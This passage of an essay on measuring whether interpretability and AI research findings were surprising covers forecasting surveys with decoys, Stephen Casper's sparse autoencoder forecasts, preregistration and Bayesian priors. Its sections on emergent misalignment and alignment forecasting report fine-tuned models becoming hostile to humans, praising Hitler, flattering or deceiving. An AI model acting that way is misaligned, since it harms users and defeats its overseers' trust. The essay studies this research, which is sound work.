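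Readers who know the result can also mistake a vague post for a prediction of it. The claim that ChatGPT has a loose plan for its stories would have seemed prescient whether researchers had found planned rhymes, planned paragraphs or planned endings. Investigators should therefore give the old text to someone who does not know the result, along with several possible findings described in equal detail, and ask which one it best supports. A text that fits improvisation as well as planning does not count as anticipating planning. Investigators should also settle the list of the finding's parts before anyone reads the old texts.

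Search terms are a less obvious source of bias, because people usually take them from the result. Someone who searches for "planning", "rhyme" and "line break" will tend to find texts that agree with the couplet paper and will miss relevant texts that use other words. The forum debate of 2022 was about "myopia", Wu and colleagues wrote of "pre-caching", and the chess researchers used "look-ahead". It would be better for someone who knows only the question to choose the terms. Here the question is how a language model writes the second line of a couplet. A language model whose training data ends before the result was published could also choose them. Whoever runs the search should then look as hard for texts that predict improvisation as for texts that predict planning.

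Even a precise match may be luck. If 30 people each propose a mechanism and each has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 79% chance that at least one is right. A lucky guess still shows that someone had considered the idea, but it is poor evidence that informed people expected it. To distinguish luck from informed expectation, investigators need to count both right and wrong guesses and check the reasons behind each. The two most detailed earlier discussions of planned rhymes disagreed. The commenter who expected planning relied on how rarely ChatGPT missed a rhyme, which is a real reason but would apply equally to a model that chose its rhyme halfway through the line.

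## Forecasts from people who have not seen the result

Old papers and forum posts record only the beliefs that people chose to publish. Asking people for forecasts can also reveal beliefs they haven't published. A team with an unreleased result can ask 40 colleagues what they expect, and learn how many expected the result, how many expected something else, and how confident they were.

A forecast here means a dated probability for a possible result, given by someone who has not seen the result. It avoids errors of memory because nobody has to recall what they expected. Fischhoff and Beyth needed the original forecasts to show that students misremembered their predictions about Nixon. A claim of surprise also needs a defined group and a fixed level of description, which the list of people asked and the wording of the question provide. Outside forecasters, unlike the authors, have little to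 gain if the result looks surprising.

### How to collect a forecast

Researchers can collect forecasts before starting most experiments. This is difficult in an open-ended search because they do not yet know what to ask about. For example, nobody could have written a survey question about comparison phrases until someone had seen them in an attribution graph. The best time to collect forecasts is therefore the few weeks between a discovery and its release, when almost nobody outside the team knows the result.

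A question that describes only the true result gives it away. The team can avoid this by mixing the result with decoys, which are other results that the same experiment might plausibly have produced, described in as much detail. For the couplet, a survey might have explained the prompt and the method and then asked which features would be active at the line break, before the second line began:

- none connected with the rhyme
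- features for the sound "it", but for no particular word
- features for a single rhyming word
- features for several rhyming words
- features for the subject of the second line, but not for its rhyme
- something else

Each forecaster divides 100% among the options. Asking how surprising each option would be is easier, but one person's "very surprising" may mean a 20% chance and another's a 1% chance. Decoys also keep the team's result secret, since forecasters cannot tell which option is real.

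Surprisal depends partly on the number of options. With ten options, a forecaster who has no idea gives each one 10%, which is a surprisal of 3.32 bits. If forecasters give the true result 6% on average, the surprisal is 4.06 bits, only 0.74 bits more than ignorance would produce. Absurd decoys lower the surprisal, because they push probability towards the true result. It therefore helps if someone who doesn't know the result writes some of the decoys, and if a few other outsiders try to pick out the real result before the survey begins.

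An average can also hide disagreement among forecasters. If half of them give the true result a 50% chance and the other half give it 2%, the average is 26%, or 1.94 bits, which matches neither group's forecast. Publishing every answer anonymously makes the split visible.

Finally, the team has to seal the answers so that nobody can change them once the result is out. It can leave a file of them with a third party, or publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one character. The file should also include the questions, because rewriting a decoy afterwards could make a sensible forecast look foolish.

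### What economists have learned from asking

Economists have collected forecasts of this kind for years, partly because they were irritated at being told their results were already known. In an interview with Counts (2019) for *Were those experiment results really so predictable?*, the economist Stefano DellaVigna describes presenting years of work and hearing someone in the audience call out, "But we knew this already!" He thinks that in most such cases, someone would have said the same about the opposite result.

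DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argue that researchers should routinely collect predictions before a study. Scientists judge a result partly by how surprising it is, yet they have no systematic record of what people believed beforehand or how the result changed their views. Such a record would also help studies that find no effect, which journals rarely publish. Researchers normally compare results with the hypothesis of no effect, so these studies seem uninteresting, but they become interesting if experts had predicted a large effect. Researchers who keep track of forecasts can also learn whose to trust. A team with a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force, but enough participants to test only three, could use its best forecasters to choose.

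The argument about null results applies to interpretability. The DeepMind team wrongly expected its sparse autoencoder probes to beat ordinary ones on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and forecasts from other groups would have shown whether that expectation was common in the field.

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt also launched the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post surveys that take 5 to 15 minutes. According to Counts, the researchers receive the forecasts after gathering their data, and the forecasters later receive the results. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes another option, in which researchers read the forecasts before running the study and use them to improve its design. This makes the forecasts a slightly worse test of surprise, because a researcher who knows what people expect can steer the study towards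 results that contradict them.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed the first 100 projects on the platform, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, the average forecast predicted the real effect quite well, although forecasters tended to overestimate it. Effects smaller than forecast are therefore normal on this platform, and anyone measuring surprise should allow for that. DellaVigna and Vivalt do so by shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

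They also found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but that expertise in the field of the study did not help and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope, in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had found something similar when they asked experts to predict how well 15 treatments, some of them financial, would motivate people doing an online task. They contacted 314 experts and received complete forecasts from 208. To the forecasters' surprise, experts with more citations, higher academic rank or work in the relevant field did not forecast better, and the average forecast was more accurate than those of 96% of the experts.

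A result can surprise most people in a field even when the average of their forecasts was close. The average is the better measure of what the field could have foreseen collectively, while the individual forecasts show how many of its members would have been surprised.

The Social Science Prediction Platform shows that collecting forecasts is practical. According to its newsletters, a survey typically receives about 50 responses, thanks to a standing panel of forecasters, and the *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post a survey if it has accepted their study before the results are in. But most of the platform's questions are about the size of an effect, measured on a scale that everyone understands. An interpretability survey would more often be about what kind of mechanism a model uses, and success with the first kind of question does not guarantee success with the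 second.

### Casper's ten forecasts about a sparse autoencoder paper

Interpretability has at least one well-documented set of outside forecasts. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had criticised the field for producing few useful tools, published ten forecasts about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out later that month and studied Claude 3 Sonnet. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has the wording of all ten forecasts on its page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The table shortens them and gives Casper's own verdict on each. The last column gives the surprisal of each outcome, calculated from Casper's probabilities.

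| What the paper would do | Forecast | Did it? | Points | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.07 |
| Give a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tune a model through the autoencoder and beat existing cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.32 |
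| Show "passive scoping" | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| Find and fix a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Detect abnormal inputs without training for it | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.15 |
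| Make arbitrary edits to the model's behaviour | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.07 |

"Passive scoping" means that a model run through its autoencoder loses abilities that never appeared in the autoencoder's training data, such as giving bomb-making instructions when jailbroken. Casper expected the first three items because earlier papers had done them. Most of the others would have shown that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques on practical tasks.

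Casper's scoring rule gives the paper 1 − p points for doing something with a forecast probability of p, and takes away p points for not doing it. The three successes earn 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26. The seven failures cost 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.00. The score is

0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74

The paper did 3 of the things Casper had assigned probabilities to, 0.74 fewer than the average of 3.74 his probabilities implied. Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed expectations.

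The rule measures how much the paper delivered, which is different from how much it surprised the forecaster. If the ten items are independent, the probability of exactly this outcome is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25

which is a surprisal of 2.0 bits. Before the paper came out, the surprisal Casper should have expected from an item with probability p was

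−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the total over the ten items is about 5.0 bits. The paper therefore surprised Casper less than he should have expected on average. It could not have surprised him less, because everything he had put above 50% happened and everything he had put below 50% did not. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, this was the one he had made most probable.

A paper can be disappointing but unsurprising when its expected score depends partly on several unlikely results. The seven unlikely items together contributed one expected success, but assuming independence, there was still about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. On that assumption, the standard deviation of the score is about 1.02 points, so −0.74 is well within the normal range.

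The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful. A team that had found one practical use for its autoencoder might well have found two, which would make having no successes more likely than the calculation suggests. But a team might also publish each success separately, which would have the opposite effect.

The verdicts affect the score more than the assumption does. Casper counted the paper's experiments on safety-relevant features as a proof of concept, but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because the paper did not compare the method with alternatives. A judge who accepted that item would have raised the score by one point, to +0.26, and the surprisal to about 3.6 bits. Forecasters and authors should agree on who will judge the outcome, and by what standard, before either sees it.

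A Manifold user then opened a market on whether at least eight of the ten predictions would have come true publicly by 26 May 2025, in a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet or better. That required at least five of the seven failed predictions to come true within about a year. An earlier copy of the page shows a 16% probability of YES. The market's creator presumed that the target had not been met, invited anyone who disagreed to make the case, and resolved the market to NO on 2 June 2025. At that probability, the NO resolution had a surprise of only 0.25 bits.

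Casper's list is a good model of how to put expectations on record, but it is weak evidence about whether a discovery was anticipated. All ten items are kinds of demonstration, and none concerns what the researchers would find inside Claude 3 Sonnet. For example, the paper reported that some features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. Casper's forecasts, however accurate, do not show whether he had thought this unlikely and so would have been surprised by it.

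Casper later made eight new forecasts about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the contents of "the next paper" depend on how a team divides its work into papers. The team might publish any one of the eight results on its own, or publish an unrelated paper first. Forecasting what will happen by a fixed date avoids this problem.

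Around the same time, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat the alternatives at some practical task within a year. Casper thought that number surprisingly low. DeepMind's disappointing results with probes were too narrow to settle the question. Still, the forecast is a dated record, independent of anyone's memory, that optimism about practical uses was respectable in 2024.

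### The survey before emergent misalignment

Before releasing the emergent misalignment result, the team that discovered it surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The researchers read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and judged how surprising or expected each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, quotes a description of the survey by Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors. He reports that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

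Later papers describe the survey in stronger terms. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) says it showed the effect to be "highly unexpected". Soligo and colleagues say that experts failed to predict it. Evans was more modest in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calling it "a little survey" in which people did not expect the finding.

"Failed to predict" is a slight overstatement, because judging how surprising a result would be is different from giving it a probability. The ratings cannot be converted into bits, but they can be compared with the ratings of the decoys. If the respondents had found most of the decoys equally surprising, the real results would not stand out, so the decoy ratings are as important as the ratings of the results. The reaction to Hitler also fits the rule that adding detail makes a statement more surprising, so a fair decoy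 would need an equally lurid detail.

Even so, the survey is much better evidence than the authors' own surprise, and the team soon used it. After the release, a reader named Will wrote that it seemed fairly straightforward that training against human interests in one area would cause broader misalignment. Evans replied that researchers who had not known the results did not expect them. Will accepted this but disagreed with those researchers. The survey showed that the researchers who took it had not found the result straightforward, but it could not show what Will would have predicted.

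Other reactions show how such a survey might sort people. One commenter had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb other preferences, and was still surprised. Another would have expected a general loss of ability, plus a narrow tendency to volunteer for hacking when working on code. This incorrect prediction would have made an excellent decoy because it is plausible and specific.

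People who find a result obvious can still make forecasts about the next one. A commenter on the post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues argued that emergent misalignment was ordinary generalisation. On this view, training moves a model towards everything that resembles the training examples, in proportion to the resemblance, and misalignment spreads as any other concept would. To test this, the commenter predicted, among other things, that base models would need far fewer training steps before giving misaligned answers, and that they would not show the sudden shift that Turner, Soligo and colleagues had seen partway through training. If such predictions come true, they are better evidence of the commenter's understanding than a claim that the original finding was unsurprising.

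The survey asked what a fine-tuned model would do, not what anyone would find in its activations. The discovery itself also came from questioning models. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves much lower scores, so the team checked whether those scores were accurate. The survey therefore provides no direct evidence about open-ended search inside networks. Soligo and colleagues later looked inside such models and found that those fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. A survey about that finding would have needed its own decoys, such as a separate representation for each dataset.

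### Asking after publication

After a result is public, a team can still look for people who haven't heard of it. They might be neuroscientists who study planning, linguists who work on verse, machine learning engineers in other areas, or students about to start in interpretability. The team should wait until their answers are final before asking whether they have heard of the finding, because asking earlier would reveal it.

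People who have never heard of a famous result probably follow the field less closely than those who have, so they are not a random sample of informed opinion. Some will also have picked up the idea without its source. For example, a student who has never heard of the couplet may have learned from a lecture that language models plan ahead. A survey can test for this by including a few well-known results from the same period. People who give all of them high probabilities have probably learned more than they realise.

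A language model whose training data end before the finding can also substitute for a human forecaster, though it is a more unusual choice. Current models will have been trained on text about the couplet result of March 2025, but open models from 2024 can still be downloaded, and the result cannot have influenced their forecasts.

Several recent studies measure how well language models forecast research results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a system could tell which of two research ideas would work better on a set of benchmarks. In a comparison with human experts, the system was right 64.4% of the time and beat them by a large margin. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model with eight billion parameters on a similar task and raised its accuracy from 20.13%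 to 77.1%. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the starting figure suggests that the untrained model had trouble with the task itself and that the improvement exaggerates how much it learned about research.

The most thorough test of current models is *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the old score, the idea behind the change and the code. The table covers the 269 changes that produced usable results. R² is the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and the slope is how much the predictions rise when the real change rises by one unit.

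| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two units, for example, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because an unusually large result nearly always depends partly on details that nobody could see in advance. For each unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, however, the real change averaged 0.80 units (R² divided by the slope, or 0.49 ÷ 0.61), so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme.

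The same effect can mislead people who judge discoveries. The largest and strangest results in any field will exceed most forecasts, even if the forecasters are good. So if someone picks out the most striking interpretability findings, the fact that nobody foresaw how striking they would be shows very little.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied a question much closer to the survey on emergent misalignment. Their forecasters predicted whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception, as measured by multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored the forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case where the fault increased above one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that read only the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48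 and 0.65. A more elaborate system scored 0.80. One model searched the dataset for harmful patterns, another rated how strongly they pushed towards each fault, and a simple statistical formula combined the ratings with how often each fault had emerged in other models.

The tested models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both released more than a year after emergent misalignment became famous. Knowledge that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour was evidently not enough for them to predict when it would happen or what kind it would be. This supports the LessWrong commenter's argument that a belief in strange generalisation is too vague to predict particular cases.

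### Leaked results, and what a model's forecast means

A language model may seem to predict a result that was in its training data. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* took its main test from published conference papers, where this is a real risk, so it added 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another project. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem by running new experiments. The training data may have included a lot about the public competitions they used, but it could not have included the outcomes of those experiments.

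If a discovery is already public, a language model can forecast it only if the model's training data predates it. The developer's stated cut-off date is only an approximate guide to this. Later rounds of training can add newer text, drafts and talks often circulate before a paper, and a search tool would give the model access to text from after the cut-off. Evaluators can check what the model knows by asking about other events from the weeks around the finding, or by testing it on similar findings from shortly before and shortly after its cut-off. If its accuracy drops sharply at that date, its correct answers about the earlier findings probably came from its training data.

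Questions about the next experiment are safer. *On Emergent Misalignment* reports a discussion of possible follow-ups with Claude 3.7, which gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model. Betley and co-authors later reported that it did, although a referee objected that they had tested base models mainly on code, which was close to the models' training data. The forecast was good, but it was about an extension of a surprising result that Claude already knew.

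An older model is also a weaker forecaster. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the R² of Opus 5.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.35 when it reasoned less, so a model from 2024, which reasons much less well, might miss things that a good researcher of that time would have seen. Its low probability for a result would then reflect its own limits. Asking it about other results from the period, some true and some invented, would show whether its probabilities are informative.

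A good forecast from a language model trained before the result was published can show how far the result followed from everything in print at the time. Unlike a survey, it cannot show what researchers believed. The model is much more like the skilled person of patent law, who is assumed to have read every relevant document, than a member of the team at Anthropic. If a model from 2024 gave planned rhymes a high probability, the result was foreseeable from the literature, but researchers may still have been sincerely surprised.

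### Suggestion, expertise and missing hypotheses

Listing the true result in a survey suggests a possibility that forecasters might never have thought of, and they may give it 10% just because it is listed. This makes the result look less surprising than it was. The error works against a team that claims surprise, so the claim is stronger if forecasters still think the result improbable after seeing it listed. Researchers can measure the error by leaving the true result off the list for half the forecasters. If people who see it give it 12%, and people who don't see it give "something else" only 5%, most of the 12% came from the suggestion.

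The forecasters may know too little for their surprise to be evidence about the finding. People who cannot read an attribution graph will be surprised by almost anything in one. The economists' results suggest that credentials are a poor way to choose forecasters, but those forecasts were about people paid to do a dull task online, which is much easier to imagine than what a transcoder will show. A better approach is to give everyone practice questions about other unpublished results, see who does well, and report the answers of interpretability researchers separately. If those researchers gave the couplet finding a 40% chance and engineers in other fields gave it 5%, it mainly surprised outsiders.

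The hardest case is a hypothesis that nobody has considered, since nobody can put it on a list in advance. Casper's ten items were all things that Casper had thought of. After a discovery, researchers can work around this by first asking forecasters to write down every outcome they can think of. Forecasters seal those answers, then see the list and give probabilities. The written answers show who had the idea unaided, and the probabilities show how likely people thought it was once they saw it. For the comparison phrases in the couplet, the written answers would matter most.

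Judges then have to decide whether a vague answer, such as "it sets up the rhyme earlier in the line", matches an outcome on the list. As with old forum posts, they should do this without knowing which outcome is real.

Researchers who design tests also have months to work, colleagues to consult, and the model to experiment on, while a survey takes perhaps half an hour. A forecasting exercise comes closer to those conditions if it gives a few teams a week with the model and offers a prize for each mechanism they propose that the unreleased result confirms.

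## Registered predictions, and telling a surprise from an error

Outsiders' forecasts show what people uninvolved in a study expected it to find. Researchers can document their own expectations by preregistering the study, which means recording their predictions and planned analysis in a time-stamped document before they see the data. If Anthropic's team had done this for the couplet, readers would not need to compare six later accounts of what it had expected.

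A failed registered prediction shows that the researchers expected a different result. Either the prediction or the measurement may have been wrong, and the more surprising the result is, the more weight the possibility of a measurement error deserves.

### What a registration documents

In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (2025), Lange, Wilcke and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses fixed beforehand, usually on new data. It is a problem when researchers report a pattern they found by exploring as one they had predicted. They can do this without intending to deceive, because hindsight bias makes people believe they expected what they found. A public, dated plan lets others compare the published analysis with the planned one.

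A registered plan can support a claim of surprise. If the plan predicts an increase and the paper reports a decrease, readers don't have to rely on the authors' memory of what they expected. But the plan records only its writers' expectations, and it doesn't show how confident they were unless it includes a probability.

Many papers do not state what their authors expected. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles on statistical methods from two biostatistics journals and found only one that explicitly stated hypotheses. Authors often wrote that their results were "as expected", so they evidently had expectations, but they usually disclosed them only along with the results.

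### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, preregistered a test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Holonomy is a geometric measure of twist. If someone carries an arrow around a small loop on a flat sheet without turning it, the arrow ends up pointing the way it started. On a curved surface it comes back rotated. Richards divided the angle of rotation θ by the area A inside the loop:

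H = |θ| ÷ A

The loops lay in planes through the model's activation space, and the geometry came from how the next layer transforms the activations. Richards predicted that holonomy would concentrate on meaningful directions, and so would be larger in a plane spanned by two active sparse autoencoder features than in one spanned by an active and an inactive feature. The study also included planes spanned by two random directions for comparison. It made 2,340 measurements, one for each combination of three kinds of plane, two settings for the size of the activation within the plane, and 390 text passages.

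The plan set 25% as the smallest difference that would matter, which is 0.223 on the natural-log scale. The prediction would count as corroborated if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 0.223, and as falsified if the whole interval lay below it. The estimate was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149, so the prediction was falsified. Planes with two active features had about 25% less holonomy than the mixed planes (95% confidence interval 14% to 36% less).

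The registered verdict was "falsified", but a difference of exactly zero, measured equally precisely, would have led to the same verdict. The reversal is an additional observation, and it is statistically clear, though the interval also includes reversals too small to matter by Richards's standard.

The study documents that one researcher, Richards, predicted the opposite of what happened. It does not show how confident Richards was or what anyone else would have predicted. It is also not an example of a hypothesis nobody had considered, because the question was in the plan and "less" was an obvious possible answer.

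Registration also did not ensure that the instrument measured what Richards wanted. Each active pair was the strongest usable pair for its passage, so the difference may reflect how strongly the features were active rather than meaning. In a check added afterwards, differences in overall distortion as the frame went around the loop accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap, but Richards leaves the cause open.

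### A list of 42 predictions

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered many more predictions. They trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it followed a girl's name with the right pronoun, as in "Sue cried because she". By step 925 of training, the model chose "she" over "he" in 94% of test items. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. When trained on simple children's stories, where such evidence is much more common, the model kept the rule.

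They recorded each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction was unscoreable if a measurement failed its own validity checks or if an edit to the training text also damaged unrelated abilities.

| What the predictions were about | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the amount of training data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive on which corpus | 4 | 0 | 0 |
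| Public models from other laboratories | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A theory of how common the evidence must be | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The mechanism of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying the rule by reversing its evidence | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the rule by adding evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Adding the evidence early or late | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a second rule ("a" or "an") | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer to new kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
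| All | 22 | 12 | 8 |

For seven of the groups, Li and Sreedhar had also named in advance a result that would count heavily against their account. Two of those results occurred.

Failed predictions are most informative when several concern the same question. When the researchers changed "she" to "he" after girls' names throughout the story corpus, the rule disappeared in all three training runs, as they had predicted. They also predicted that adding evidence to the web text would bring the rule back, but it did not, even at three times the density at which the rule persists in the stories. They then registered a new prediction that the same evidence would work if the model saw all of it before the point of collapse, and none of the three runs recovered. One of the paper's main conclusions, that such rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore, is therefore partly a documented surprise.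 The researchers were already predicting the collapse on web text when they registered the main experiment, so that result is not a documented surprise.

However, a count of failures is a poor measure of surprise. It gives a prediction about a public model that failed by 0.008 the same weight as the failure to restore the rule. The list also doesn't include probabilities. Of the 34 predictions that Li and Sreedhar could score, 65% passed and 12 failed. If they had been 65% sure of each prediction, they should have expected about 12 failures. If they had been 95% sure, they should have expected about two, and 12 would mean they understood their model much less well than they thought.

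### What the time stamps prove

Both studies kept their plans in Git, a system that records successive versions of files. Each saved version includes a code computed from the one before, so altering an old version changes the codes of all the later ones. A Git history is therefore good evidence of the order in which someone saved the files, but weaker evidence of the dates, which come from the author's own computer. Someone could also build an entire false history in an afternoon.

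Li and Sreedhar released their plan, its dated amendments and their code. Richards released the plan, including one revision made after discovering that a pilot measurement had been taken at the wrong point in the network. Richards also archived the record with Zenodo, a public repository, but the archive includes the results, so its date cannot show that the plan was written before them.

Outsiders can compare the published predictions with the registered ones, look for failed predictions missing from the paper, and rerun the code. Training all of Li and Sreedhar's models takes about 36 hours on one graphics processor. But outsiders cannot check whether the authors had already seen a result when they wrote down the prediction.

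Other recent studies vary in how much they let outsiders verify:

- *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has the strongest date. Its authors registered the plan for their fourth study with the Open Science Framework, an independent registry, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026.
- *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on time-stamped files in the project's own repository, and acknowledges that these are "not a third-party registry".
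- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every registered prediction with its outcome, but its authors are withholding ten of the frozen files for now.
- *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists the analyses that its authors had not registered. The registration itself is due to appear with the code.

Even an independent registry proves only that a document existed by a certain time. Preregistration mainly guards against researchers who see a result and then claim to have predicted it. Someone who wants to look surprised could instead run the experiment first and then register a prediction opposite to the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that an extra run of such an experiment can take seconds and cost pennies. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template in which researchers describe their pilot tests and confirm that data collection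 has not begun, but accepts that this cannot guarantee honesty.

Predictions are safer when they are about data that do not yet exist, such as results from a model that another company has not released. Li and Sreedhar come close to this. They trained 18 further models, registered two predictions about them, and published the code that identifies those predictions. Readers have to trust their statement that they have not looked at the results, but they can no longer change the predictions unnoticed.

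### Hypotheses that nobody can list

All of these studies tested hypotheses that someone had already thought of. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* argues that this is often not possible in a young field. Researchers in a mature science can test one known theory against another, but interpretability researchers do not yet know which hypotheses to consider. The paper compares them to a physicist in the 1800s who tries to explain why the Sun shines and misses nuclear physics. If this is right, preregistration will miss the most important discoveries, because researchers can't register predictions about mechanisms they haven't imagined.

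This is a good argument against requiring every discovery to begin as a registered hypothesis. But researchers who are exploring can still register three useful things.

One prediction researchers can register is the mechanism they expect. Before tracing the couplet, the team could have written down the two paths it expected to find. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to imagine the right answer.

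They can also register a probability for "something not listed". One project's result is weak evidence, but results from many projects can test Olah and Jermyn's argument. If a team gives unlisted mechanisms a probability of 0.2 in each of 20 projects, it should expect to find about four. Suppose it finds eleven. A count that high would occur less than once in a thousand times if 0.2 were right and the projects were independent, so the team's lists are much worse than it believed. If it finds three, it can list the relevant hypotheses fairly well after all. Someone outside the team should decide what counts as unlisted.

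Finally, researchers can register a test after the discovery but before collecting new data. For example, Lindsey and colleagues could have registered a minimum success rate before they tried steering the model on other poems. Li and Sreedhar did something similar when they registered the test of timing after their first attempts at restoration failed.

Vaccaro gives a similar answer to the complaint that preregistration prevents chance discoveries. Researchers can still explore if they label the work as exploratory, and a surprising result is more credible when they label it honestly and then confirm it in a registered study than when they present it as if they had predicted it. The registered study shows only that the finding is real, so evidence that nobody anticipated it has to come from the expectations written down at the start.

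### Why surprise first counts against a finding

Anthropic's researchers reasonably suspected a bug when they found unexpected features for the word "the". A result that seemed improbable beforehand is more likely than others to be a mistake, and Bayes' rule quantifies how much more likely.

Suppose a method detects real effects 80% of the time, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is nothing to find. If a finding had a probability p of being true beforehand, then after a positive result its probability is

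0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

For a finding with a prior probability of 0.5, the probability that a positive result is correct is 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%. For one with a prior of 0.05, it is 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or 30%. Out of 1,000 ideas with a prior of 0.05, 50 are true, and the method detects 40 of them. It also gives 95 false alarms among the other 950, so most of its positive results for such improbable ideas are wrong even though the method is fairly good.

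| Prior probability | After one positive result | After a second, independent one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 77% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds by eight, so a third would take the surprising finding to 96%. The initial penalty is therefore temporary, provided the tests are independent. Two tests that use the same sparse autoencoder and the same prompts may share a flaw. If a false positive in the first test means the second has a 50% chance of giving one too, the second positive result raises the probability from 30% to only 40%.

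Hindsight bias also distorts this calculation. If a good explanation leads readers to remember a prior of 0.05 as 0.2, they will give the finding a probability of 67% after one positive result, when they should give it 30%. They will be less surprised by the finding than they should be, and will trust it too much.

How likely a surprising finding is to be real depends on why it was surprising. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* points out that a result may be surprising because the theory seemed unlikely, or because nobody thought the method would work. Suppose an effect is probably real, with a prior of 0.8, but a crude probe has only a 20% chance of detecting it and the same 10% rate of false alarms. A positive result then has a probability of 0.18 beforehand, or 2.5 bits of surprisal. A positive result for the improbable finding had a probability of 0.135, or 2.9 bits.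 The two results are almost equally surprising, but after them the probable effect has an 89% chance of being real and the improbable one 30%.

Some evidence from psychology suggests that surprising findings are less reliable. In 2015 a large collaboration reported attempts to repeat 100 published studies. As Vaccaro recounts, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The correlation between how surprising the original result was and whether the repeat succeeded was −0.24, so more surprising effects replicated less often. This relationship is weak, and the strength of the original statistical evidence predicted replication somewhat better. The surprise ratings may also suffer from hindsight bias, since nobody can rate how surprising a published result is without knowing the result.

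*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* treats the idea that surprising findings replicate less often as one that still needs testing in that field. The same caution applies to interpretability, where the arithmetic is a better reason to be suspicious of surprising findings than the data from psychology.

### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn propose another reason to trust a surprising observation. It may show what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so intricate that it "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". The observer may not understand the pattern, but can be confident that it reflects something in the object being studied.

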